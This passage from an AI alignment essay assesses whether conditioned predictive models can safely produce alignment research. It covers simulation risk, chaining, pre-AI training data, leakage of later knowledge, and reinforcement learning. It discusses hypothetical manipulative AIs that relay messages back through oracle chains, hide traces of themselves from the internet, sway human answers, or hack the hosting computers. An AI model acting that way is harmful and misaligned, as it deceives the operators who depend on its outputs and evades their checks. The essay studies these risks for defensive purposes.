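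This rules out most uses of "factored cognition", which splits a hard problem into small questions and combines the answers. Many versions pass answers from one question to the next. In amplification, for example, a person answers a question with the model's help on smaller questions, and the developer trains the model on the result. A conditioned predictor can safely handle only pieces that don't need one another's answers. Training the model on the combined answers would make matters worse by teaching it that AI writes this kind of text. The predictor can, however, help the operator find pieces that can be handled separately. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on researchers having published a promising way to divide up alignment.

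A model that cares about accuracy over a whole chain of predictions could also choose early predictions that make later ones easier. A version of this problem had already come up in Armstrong's 2019 oracle contest. Hubinger proposed that, after an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle would be rewarded for matching the person's answer. Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the person more predictable.

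Another contestant warned about using a chain of oracles to relay messages from further in the future than any one prediction reaches. If a hostile AI appears at the far end of the chain, it can write a message that each oracle passes back to the one before. The reader would then be exposed to the dangers of a long-horizon prediction, even if every prediction in the chain had a short horizon.

Jermyn's alternative for serial research is to make AI arrive later in the predicted world, which allows a longer single run of research but makes that world less plausible. He suggests first conditioning on the United States banning exports of its designs for machine-learning chips. He thinks such a ban is fairly plausible, and it would delay chip production by a few years while new factories were built. Only then would he condition on larger social changes that turn people away from AI. The order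 matters because a sudden, unlikely change in human values looks like manipulation if powerful AI might already exist.

Agents can use chains without having to pretend that people did the earlier work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents work on the same alignment failure in parallel. Each reads a shared survey and leaderboard, chooses a method, tests it and posts the result for the others. Every round begins with a fresh session, so the agents use the shared record to build on earlier rounds.

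Three experiments from October 2026 show how much this can help:

- Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that independent runs of the same agent often got stuck at quite different scores, even with a lot more computing power. They periodically split an agent into several copies, which kept its files but started a new conversation, and continued from the copy that scored best. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this scored 44.4% higher than picking the best of several independent runs with the same computing budget.
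- In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared experience wrote code for graphics chips that ran with 1.9–27.5% less delay than code from agents exploring independently. Sharing without the roles did worse than the two together.
- *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that progress levels off under a fixed budget, whether one agent runs for longer or several run separately. Four agents that communicated, with forgetting built in, beat strong parallel alternatives by 10% on average.

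These tasks are scored automatically, so the gains may not carry over to theory. The comparison is also a little unfair to predictions, because a prediction of five years of research already includes people reading and building on one another's work. Predictions are at a disadvantage only between runs, so the disadvantage matters more as the safe length of a run gets shorter.

### How the risk adds up

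Parallel runs avoid the improbable conditions of a chain, but each has its own simulation risk. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that a single manipulative output is enough for disaster. If each run independently has a 1% risk, the chance that 100 runs all avoid a manipulative AI is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Hubinger and colleagues expect an operator to encounter a manipulative AI after roughly 1/p runs, where p is the risk per run.

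However, the risks may be correlated from the operator's point of view. Suppose the model assigns a probability of effectively 0 or 1 to its predicted worlds containing a manipulative AI, and the operator doesn't know which. Then either every run is safe or every run is manipulative. If the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the runs are manipulative, the probability that all of them are safe is 99%, whether there are 100 runs or 10,000.

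The truth is probably in between. For example, the operator might think it 90% likely that the model's risk is 0.1% per run, and 10% likely that it is 9.1%. The average risk is still 1%, but a long series of runs is much safer than if each run had an independent 1% risk.

| The operator's view of the risk | All of 10 runs escape | All of 100 runs escape |
|---|---|---|
| An independent 1% in every run | 90% | 37% |
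| Probably 0.1% per run, possibly 9.1% | 93% | 81% |
| All runs safe or all manipulative | 99% | 99% |

A manipulative AI could work against this. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that it might keep signs of its existence off the internet, the model's only source of information about the world. This wouldn't change the average probability that the model assigns to such an AI, but it would leave the model less certain whether one exists. The risks of separate runs would then be more independent of each other. Lucassen and Hubinger consider the size of this effect an important unknown for any plan with many runs.

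The operator can't detect manipulation by looking at the outputs, since a competent manipulator would also produce a hundred convincing papers. Hubinger and colleagues consider comparing similar runs and taking a majority vote. This could filter out an occasional bad answer, but only if a single prediction of a manipulative AI isn't already catastrophic. It might be if the predicted AI would try to hack the computers the model runs on.

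Safety and usefulness also conflict here. The risks are most likely to be correlated if the conditions are very similar, but similar conditions are likely to produce similar research. Trammell observes that two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one. He adds that the biases of today's models are highly correlated across copies, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

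*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives some evidence for this. In its tests on 100 open-ended requests, each model kept giving similar answers to the same request, even with settings that strongly encouraged variety. Different models also gave answers similar to one another's. An accurate predictor of human researchers should produce more varied predictions, because real researchers disagree. Jermyn's "Direct" request would make the predictions vary even more. But a hundred runs would probably still amount to fewer than a hundred research groups.

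### One request or two?

An operator also has to decide how much of a plan to put into each run. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers a plan with two independent steps, an easy one that succeeds 90% of the time and a hard one that succeeds 10% of the time. Each step can be predicted or carried out in reality. If the prior probability of a world without a manipulative AI is 0.9, the options compare as follows.

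| Approach | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both steps together | 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.1) | 0.45 |
| Carry out the easy step, predict the hard one | 0.9 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1) | 0.43 |
| Predict each step separately | 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.1) × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1) | 0.42 |
| Carry out both | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Predict the easy step, carry out the hard one | 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.1) × 0.1 | 0.09 |

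Nearly all of the benefit comes from predicting the hard step, but requesting the easy one also helps. People who carry out the easy step themselves fail 10% of the time. If they add it to the request instead, the model predicts only worlds where that step succeeded, and the condition becomes only slightly less likely. Lucassen and Hubinger show that predicting both steps together always beats predicting one and carrying out the other.

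Whether to use one run or two depends on how hard the steps are. If their chances of success are x₁ and x₂, and n is the prior probability of a world without a manipulative AI, the formulas imply that separate runs are better when:

x₁ + x₂ < 2 − 1/n

At n = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.89. The probabilities of the steps above add up to 1, which is more than 0.89, so one run is slightly better. If both steps had a 10% chance, two runs would succeed 22% of the time and a single run only 8%. Two runs face the prior risk of a manipulative AI twice, but a single run requires a 1-in-100 event, which is much more suspicious than either 1-in-10 event alone. If the risks in the two runs were correlated, separate runs would do even better.

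Parallel predictions are therefore most valuable for problems with several steps that are each unlikely to succeed. But the calculation applies only if work on the second step can begin without the result of the first. Otherwise, the second run has to assume that the first result already exists, which brings back the problem of chaining.

### Working to a deadline

The two-step calculation gives each step a fixed chance of success, so it leaves out the risk of finishing too late. Lucassen and Hubinger's deadline example includes that risk. In their example, the research takes 35 years on average, and advanced AI arrives in 25. The research finish date minus the AI arrival date has a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 years. The research finishes first only if this difference is below zero.

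Saving time with predictions moves the mean gap closer to zero. A time saving is worth a simulation risk of up to 1 minus the ratio of the old chance of success to the new one.

| Years saved | Research finishes first | Total risk worth accepting | Risk worth accepting for the last five years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | – | – |
| 5 | 24% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 84% | 52% |
| 15 | 76% | 90% | 34% |
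| 20 | 92% | 91% | 17% |

The final column matters to an operator deciding whether to make more predictions. Each further time saving justifies less risk than the one before. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest adding tasks until the risk outweighs the time saved. They also suggest fitting as much work as possible into the part of each run before an AI is likely to appear.

With these dates, predicting years ahead adds almost no risk of running into AI. If AI arrives after 25 years, give or take five, a ten-year prediction would run into it less than once in 700 times. Forecasts now put AI's arrival much sooner, so that risk is higher.

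Suppose that AI arrives after three years, with a standard deviation of one year, and that alignment needs ten years, with a standard deviation of three. Assume that predicting a given number of years of research saves the same number of years and, pessimistically, that any advanced AI in the predicted world writes a manipulative output. The operator adds no condition to delay AI.

| Years predicted | Research finishes first if the prediction is sound | No AI yet in the predicted world | Overall chance of success |
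|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | – | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 98% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 84% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 17% | 16% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 26% | 2% | 0.6% |

The best request makes success about four times as likely, but it still fails about 95% of the time. A five-year request, modest under the older dates, is now worse than making no prediction. In the table, the arrival of AI in the predicted world is independent of its arrival in the real one. If the two are correlated, longer requests do somewhat better, because a world where AI comes late is also one where researchers have time to finish, but the best request is still around three years.

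Parallel runs could help a lot if most of those ten years of research can be split up. But if each three-year run carries a 50% risk, the chance that ten independent runs all avoid it is about one in a thousand. For ten one-year runs, the chance is 79%. A short deadline therefore favours many brief predictions of work that splits easily, which agents can already do in parallel.

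## What is lost by keeping AI out of the predicted world?

Even a short request with little simulation risk can return poor research, because a world without advanced AI is hard to predict. A developer can either remove AI from the training data, which leaves the model with less to learn from, or train on everything and then give the model a condition that contradicts much of that data. Either way, the predicted researchers have no advanced AI to experiment on, so the model has to supply their experimental results itself.

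### Training only on text from before advanced AI

Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing from the training data anything that makes the condition implausible. If no document mentions AI, a world without it needs no special explanation, which reduces simulation risk. But this fails if the model starts to predict the filter. Twenty-first-century writing that never mentions AI has odd gaps, and a good predictor might infer from them that someone had filtered the data.

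Filtering by date avoids most of these gaps. Several groups have trained models only on old text, usually to study history or to test forecasting without hindsight. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they trained it on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models in Polish and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with 80 billion tokens of training text and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

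Luo and colleagues compared several such models with ordinary ones on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25%. The two ARC tests contain school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the ending that best continues a passage.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43% | 28% | 36% |
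| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | 66% |

The best old-text model performs slightly better than GPT-2 XL, which has about an eighth as many parameters, and far worse than Qwen3-4B, which has less than a third as many. The comparison puts old-text models at a disadvantage, though, because some of the questions need facts that nobody had in 1930, and Qwen3-4B's developers trained it on far more text.

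For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The two did about equally well on basic language and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Scanning errors probably account for some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

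For a given amount of computation, old text is not much worse than new text. The bigger problem is that old text is scarce, and nobody can produce more. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be roughly four years behind current ones.

A 1930 cutoff is also far too early for alignment research. The model has never encountered a digital computer, so it can't get far with a textbook on aligning neural networks. Levine and colleagues showed models of this kind example programs in Python and asked for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small edit to an example. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

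A later cutoff would keep computers and most of the internet in the predicted world. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024, so a developer could in principle choose a cutoff just before whichever AI it wants to exclude. The largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters, but they show that the method also works for recent dates.

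Unfortunately, people learned most of what they know about modern AI in the last few years. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much that knowledge helps prediction. Wen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to judge which of two AI research ideas had worked better. GPT-4.1, whose original training data ran to June 2024, improved from 52% to 77% accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo, whose data ended in September 2021, improved only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that both its older data and its weaker general ability contributed to the gap.

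Even a strict cutoff lets some later information through. An early version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can get in because old books can have modern introductions and archives sometimes record the wrong date. Scanning software that uses AI makes fewer errors but tends to insert modern facts. A few such leaks do little harm to a history project, but they matter more in alignment research, where the developer is trying to exclude facts about AI.

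AI can also get in when the model is trained to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. One version started answering in the style of an internet list. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by building each training answer from the words of a single old document and a short list of common words such as "the". Claude still wrote some of the questions, which human reviewers then checked.

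### Telling a model to ignore what it has learned

A developer who wants the abilities of a current model has to train on recent text, which describes a world full of AI. The model then has to predict as if much of that text were wrong.

In 2023 the evidence on whether models could write as if from a future date was informal. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to write from the viewpoint of the present even when told to write from a later date, for example by using "today" to mean the real date. They had planned to include an example in which adding a future date to a title seemed to produce a better attempt at solving alignment, but dropped it when further tests convinced them the effect wasn't clearly real.

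Researchers have since tested this properly, mostly to use past events to measure how well models forecast. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They used 675 questions about facts, 303 about words whose meaning had changed, and 689 about events whose outcome depended on something that happened after that date.

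| What the model should ignore | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A later meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| The effects of a later event | When are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The answer to the last question should be 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have foreseen that a pandemic would delay the Games. The models usually answered 2021. They could leave out the pandemic when asked about it directly, but not when asked about something it had affected.

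This matters a great deal because an AI-free world differs from the real one mainly in effects of this kind. Without advanced AI, people would have built different chips, founded different companies and worked on different research questions. Few of these differences would appear in the condition, so the model would have to infer the rest.

Better prompts help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff in one sentence, recall a few relevant facts with their dates, and then answer. On a stricter version of the third test, this raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, from 51% to 66%. (These figures aren't comparable with the 19% above because the questions were selected differently.) Asking GPT-4o instead to think step by step lowered its success rate to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up events the model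 was supposed to ignore.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether later knowledge still affected a model's forecasts when its answers didn't mention it. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site and told them to use only information from before 2023. About 200 of the questions had been settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups equally well, but they did much better on the first group, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

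The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, but GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. This is good evidence that leaked knowledge caused the difference.

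The leak was also hard to see. At least 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet their forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. Models trained to reason wrote the cleanest explanations and had the largest gaps. Gao and colleagues had found reasoning models better than others at ignoring the effects of later events, with success rates of 48–72%. The two results may be compatible, because a model can switch to the right answer when told to and still use its later knowledge to set probabilities. This hidden use of later knowledge is worse for an operator than a failure to switch answers, because reading the output won't reveal it.

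Some leakage might even improve the research. If the model has learned which ideas about neural networks worked, its imagined researchers might happen to choose those ideas. But the model conditions each page on the pages before it, and a researcher who keeps guessing correctly about machines that nobody has built looks more and more like someone who lives in a world with those machines, or like an AI. This weakens the condition that was supposed to make the research safe.

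The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. A worldwide ban on AI research would belong to the second group.

None of these experiments tested quite what Hubinger and colleagues proposed. They all involved telling a chatbot to pretend, whereas the proposal gives a predictive model documents as evidence that the imagined world is real. Training on text labelled with its date and web address might make that evidence more convincing. But the models in these tests only had to leave things out, while the proposal also requires the model to fill in decades of consistent history that never happened, which is probably harder.

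Jermyn's later version, with a ban that starts next year, avoids the false past but leaves existing AI in the predicted world.

### Predicting experiments that nobody can run

Much of what people know about AI comes from building a system and seeing what it does. Under the ban in Patient Research, nobody can train anything like a modern language model. If a predicted paper reports how such a language model behaves, its results are the predictive model's guesses about experiments, and the predicted research can be no more reliable than those guesses.

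Sampling makes the guesses somewhat worse. Suppose an experiment has two possible results, and the available evidence gives one a 70% chance and the other 30%. A forecaster who always names the likelier result is right 70% of the time. But a predictive model asked for one paper produces the likelier result only 70% of the time and the other 30%, so the paper matches reality with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The operator can get back to 70% by sampling many papers and taking the most common result, but only if the papers all describe the same experiment.

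Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and had models predict which idea in each pair did better on most of the paper's tests. Each of the 1,585 pairs used for evaluation included at least one idea that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77% of the time after training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with a search tool for older papers. Other leading models of early 2025, which had the search tool but not the training, did no better than chance.

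Twenty-five researchers who specialised in the relevant topics also judged 45 of the pairs. Majority votes of five researchers were right on 22 pairs, and the trained model was right on 29. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the researchers' score to 27. Seven pairs is a small margin, but it is striking that the experts had such difficulty with ideas in their own fields. The model was also right 64% of the time on a set of unpublished ideas, which rules out its having simply seen the answers.

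A model that learns this kind of judgement in one field may not be able to use it in another. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas about language processing. It was right on 77% of new pairs from the same field, against 61% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. On recent pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, it fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5. An answer counted only if the model gave it again when the two ideas swapped places, so random guessing would score 25%. Still, alignment research under a long ban would be further from the training data than molecules are from language processing.

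Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than predicting a measurement. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five recent models predict how 288 proposed changes to small machine-learning programs would affect their scores, then ran the changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the real outcomes (an R² of 0.49). The weakest model's R² was 0.13.

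All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a move of about 1.2. In one case, a model proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in a program that identifies dog breeds, expecting it to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a substantial fall, but the score rose by one standard deviation. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

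These figures overstate how well a model would predict an AI-free world. Bansal and colleagues' models had a working program, its real score and usually the exact code of the proposed change. Researchers in an AI-free world would have no working program to start from. However, Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the apparent error is noise that no predictor could have avoided.

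Real results from earlier experiments help predictions most. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 2,653 experiments, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They measured how well a model could rank untested changes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Without earlier results, the model averaged 0.51 across five kinds of experiment. When it was shown earlier results from the same kind of experiment, the average rose to 0.77. They tested 13 models on one of these kinds, and the weakest model with earlier results beat the strongest without them. Giving a model much more time to reason had little effect by comparison.

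Records from other systems helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five small language models. Results don't always carry over between systems, even similar ones. In one case, most of the records suggested that a variant of a training algorithm would improve a model. The model already used that algorithm, and the variant made it worse.

An AI-free world would have almost no such records. An operator could add real ones to the condition, but then the condition would describe a world where people had built those AI systems. The compromise is again a ban that starts next year. Researchers in that world would keep all the results so far and could go on studying existing models. But they could also consult predictive models, which brings back the problem of predictions about predictions. And what they learned about existing models might not hold for the more powerful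 ones that alignment research is meant to make safe.

The other sciences give less cause for optimism, although the evidence is a year old. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Models from 2025 and earlier were right 14–26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes were predictable. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their stated confidence.

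This suggests that real experts could read a predicted paper, accept the results that anyone in the field would have expected, and rerun the others. But the AI researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than a coin toss, so experts may not be able to sort results this well in AI. Rerunning experiments also takes up some of the time the prediction was supposed to save.

### From one experiment to years of research

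All these studies test one step at a time, and Bansal and colleagues leave predicting a sequence of ideas to future work. A research programme lasting years may depend on dozens of results, each determining what to try next.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a conclusion depends on several results all being right, and that the model gets each one right independently. The 77% row uses the accuracy that Wen and colleagues found, and the 82% row uses the accuracy that Bansal and colleagues found.

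| Accuracy on each result | All of 5 right | All of 10 right | All of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 82% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Real research tolerates errors better than this. Many conclusions rest on several independent lines of evidence, so one wrong result need not overturn them. Researchers also discover their mistakes, because an experiment that builds on a false result tends to fail.

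But a prediction mostly lacks that correction. Once a predicted paper reports a false result, the model predicts the next paper from text that includes that result. It is then likely to predict that the follow-up experiment succeeds, because follow-ups to true results usually do. Predicted researchers could therefore spend ten years building a consistent theory of systems that don't exist. A model that understands the subject well enough might predict that the follow-up fails, but only if its knowledge of the real answer outweighs the earlier paper.

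Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. People run experiments mainly when they don't know the result, and the most valuable results are often surprises. Bansal and colleagues' models all underestimated large effects, so predicted research would probably contain too few surprising discoveries. An alignment method failing unexpectedly in a more powerful model is the sort of result researchers would most want to know about.

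Agents avoid this problem by checking some of their predictions. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model chose the better of two machine-learning programs only 61.5% of the time, but an agent that used such guesses to decide which programs to run reached good solutions six times faster. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) replaced real runs with predicted ones during an agent's training, which made the training three to four times faster. Mediocre guesses are useful if somebody tests the promising options afterwards, but nobody in a world without AI can test guesses about advanced AI.

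Models trained on old text could show how well predictions hold up over years. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such a model can arrive at inventions from after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. A closer test would be to ask the model to predict the research of the five or ten years after its cutoff, then compare its answers with what people actually wrote. So far they have published only a cruder measure, based on the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the effect levelled off. This is weak evidence about research, but it suggests that a model's picture of the world becomes noticeably less accurate within a few decades.

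### Does theory need experiments?

Some research doesn't need experiments, including the proofs in Patient Research and Soares's examples of serial work. If alignment mostly requires finding the right concepts, researchers might lose fairly little by working without AI.

Machine-checked proofs seem especially suitable because nobody has to trust their author. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker is sound, even a manipulative AI can't make it accept a false proof.

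However, Hubinger and colleagues thought that few useful outputs could be formally verified. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. A theorem about a neural network applies to a real system only if its assumptions accurately describe that system and the conditions in which people will use it, and checking this may take experiments. Somebody also has to define "safe" or "aligned" in formal terms. A manipulative AI could mislead people with a valid proof by using a definition that leaves out something important.

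People could guard against this by writing the definitions and the theorem themselves and asking the model only for the proof. But then it hardly matters whether a person or an AI agent writes the proof, because the checker would catch any mistakes. For this kind of work, there is little reason to keep AI out of the predicted world.

The proposal is therefore most useful for theory that a machine can't check, such as choosing definitions, judging which assumptions are realistic, or explaining why a whole approach will fail. This work needs fewer experiments, and who wrote it matters more because a reader can't easily detect a subtle flaw. But there is also the least evidence that models can predict this kind of work well. Wen, Mule, Bansal and their colleagues could all score predictions against measured results, while a new definition of alignment has no comparable result to measure.

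## How much capability is lost by predicting people instead of training an agent?

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues expected their method to lose very little capability, at least until AI could do things that no group of people could. They assumed that the first very powerful AI systems would be language models, so a developer who conditions a model carefully would only need to get as much out of it as a less careful developer does. Since then, developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which has made the rival systems stronger and made it less clear that a finished model still predicts anything.

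### The 2023 case for parity

Pre-training used the vast majority of the computing power in 2023, and Hubinger and colleagues guessed that later training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. In that case, conditioning could bring out the same abilities. Predicting a human researcher might even be simpler than turning models into helpful, harmless and honest assistants, which developers were already attempting. They hoped that choosing conditions carefully would take only a little extra work.

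An agent's most obvious advantage is long-term planning. One reply is that people make long-term plans too, so a model that predicts people well will also predict their planning. A predicted research director can set priorities, notice that a project is failing and move staff to another one, even though the model has no goal beyond prediction.

Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the paper, also argued in 2024 that an agent that chooses actions by their consequences must contain a predictive model, which a developer might be able to extract. A developer can also turn a predictor into an agent by adding software that proposes actions and evaluates the predicted outcomes. Hudson concluded that very strong predictors and very strong agents will arrive together by default. But the predictors and agents may not be equally good at research, because an agent needs to forecast the effects of its own actions,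 which is a different skill from forecasting what a group of strangers would write over five years.

Hubinger and colleagues also warned in a footnote that "all bets are off" if something replaces the usual recipe of pre-training followed by fine-tuning.

### How much of training is still prediction?

Developers still use that recipe but have changed the proportions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI increased pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Progress in scaling up pre-training then slowed, and developers turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

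The clearest recent figure comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), which describes a coding model built with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous version, on the same pre-trained model. Training after pre-training used more computing power than pre-training itself, so prediction accounted for less than half the total. The share used after pre-training may be unusually high here, because software tests make it easy to reward good code automatically.

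*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. If so, someone who only conditioned that base model would have missed all of that progress except what better prompts could recover.

Computing power is only a rough guide to where a model's abilities come from, though. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model use 100 times more computation on its answers raised it from about 20% to 80%. He estimated that matching the second gain would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this figure shaky, because it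 relies on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis, and newer training methods are probably more efficient. But a developer could plausibly use half its computing power for reinforcement learning and get much less than half of the model's abilities from it.

Two studies looked at how best to divide a fixed training budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in experiments that small budgets were best spent mostly on pre-training, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting model. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses theory and reaches a somewhat different answer, in which pre-training gets the largest share and the best share for reinforcement learning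 rises with the budget before falling again.

Both results suggest that developers will keep building strong predictors on the way to building agents. Rush also reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a model that predicts better before reinforcement learning performs better after it. So the predictor that the proposal needs will probably exist. It is harder to tell how much capability a developer gives up by not training that predictor into an agent.

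### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Several findings support the 2023 guess that later training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured how often a model solved a problem on its first try and how often at least one of 16 tries succeeded. More reinforcement learning kept improving the first-try rate, but spending the same computing power on further pre-training sometimes improved the 16-try rate more. We would expect this if pre-training widens the range of problems a model can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning makes its good answers more frequent.

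The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for this process. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts beat the average by Ā, each batch of training strengthens it by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts gets 50 times the push of an equally useful one that appears in 1%, and a behaviour that never appears gets none. Beam's developers fitted the constant on one training run and used the equation to predict how much reward other runs would gain. Reward rises while attempts still differ in quality, and levels off near the score the model would get if only the best of several attempts counted.

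*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao et al., 2026) found that the change to a model's weights is also simple. Keeping only the most important direction of change recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Such a simple change seems unlikely to store many new skills, although it might be enough to switch on skills the model already had.

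Epoch AI, by contrast, says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, no matter how much computation they used when answering. Its examples are many of the tasks that METR, an independent evaluator, uses to measure how long a task AI can complete. Models can do these largely because they have learned to use long outputs well, including reasoning, tool calls and drafts.

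These findings can be reconciled. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a pre-trained model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 120 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raises each step to 98%, the model will complete the long task 36% of the time. It can now do a task that it couldn't have completed before in any practical number of attempts, even though it hasn't learned any new kind of step.

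So the guess from 2023 could be correct even if the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Conditioning on an expert author should also make each step more reliable, but to compete with a trained agent, it has to make each step nearly as reliable as training does. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, the model in this example would complete the task only 0.5% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning as a form of conditioning

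This loss would matter less if a developer could use reinforcement learning and still have a predictor at the end. A mathematical result suggests that this may be possible. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its pre-trained version. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ is the pre-trained model, π is the model in training, r(x) is the reward for an output x, and β sets the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

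J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

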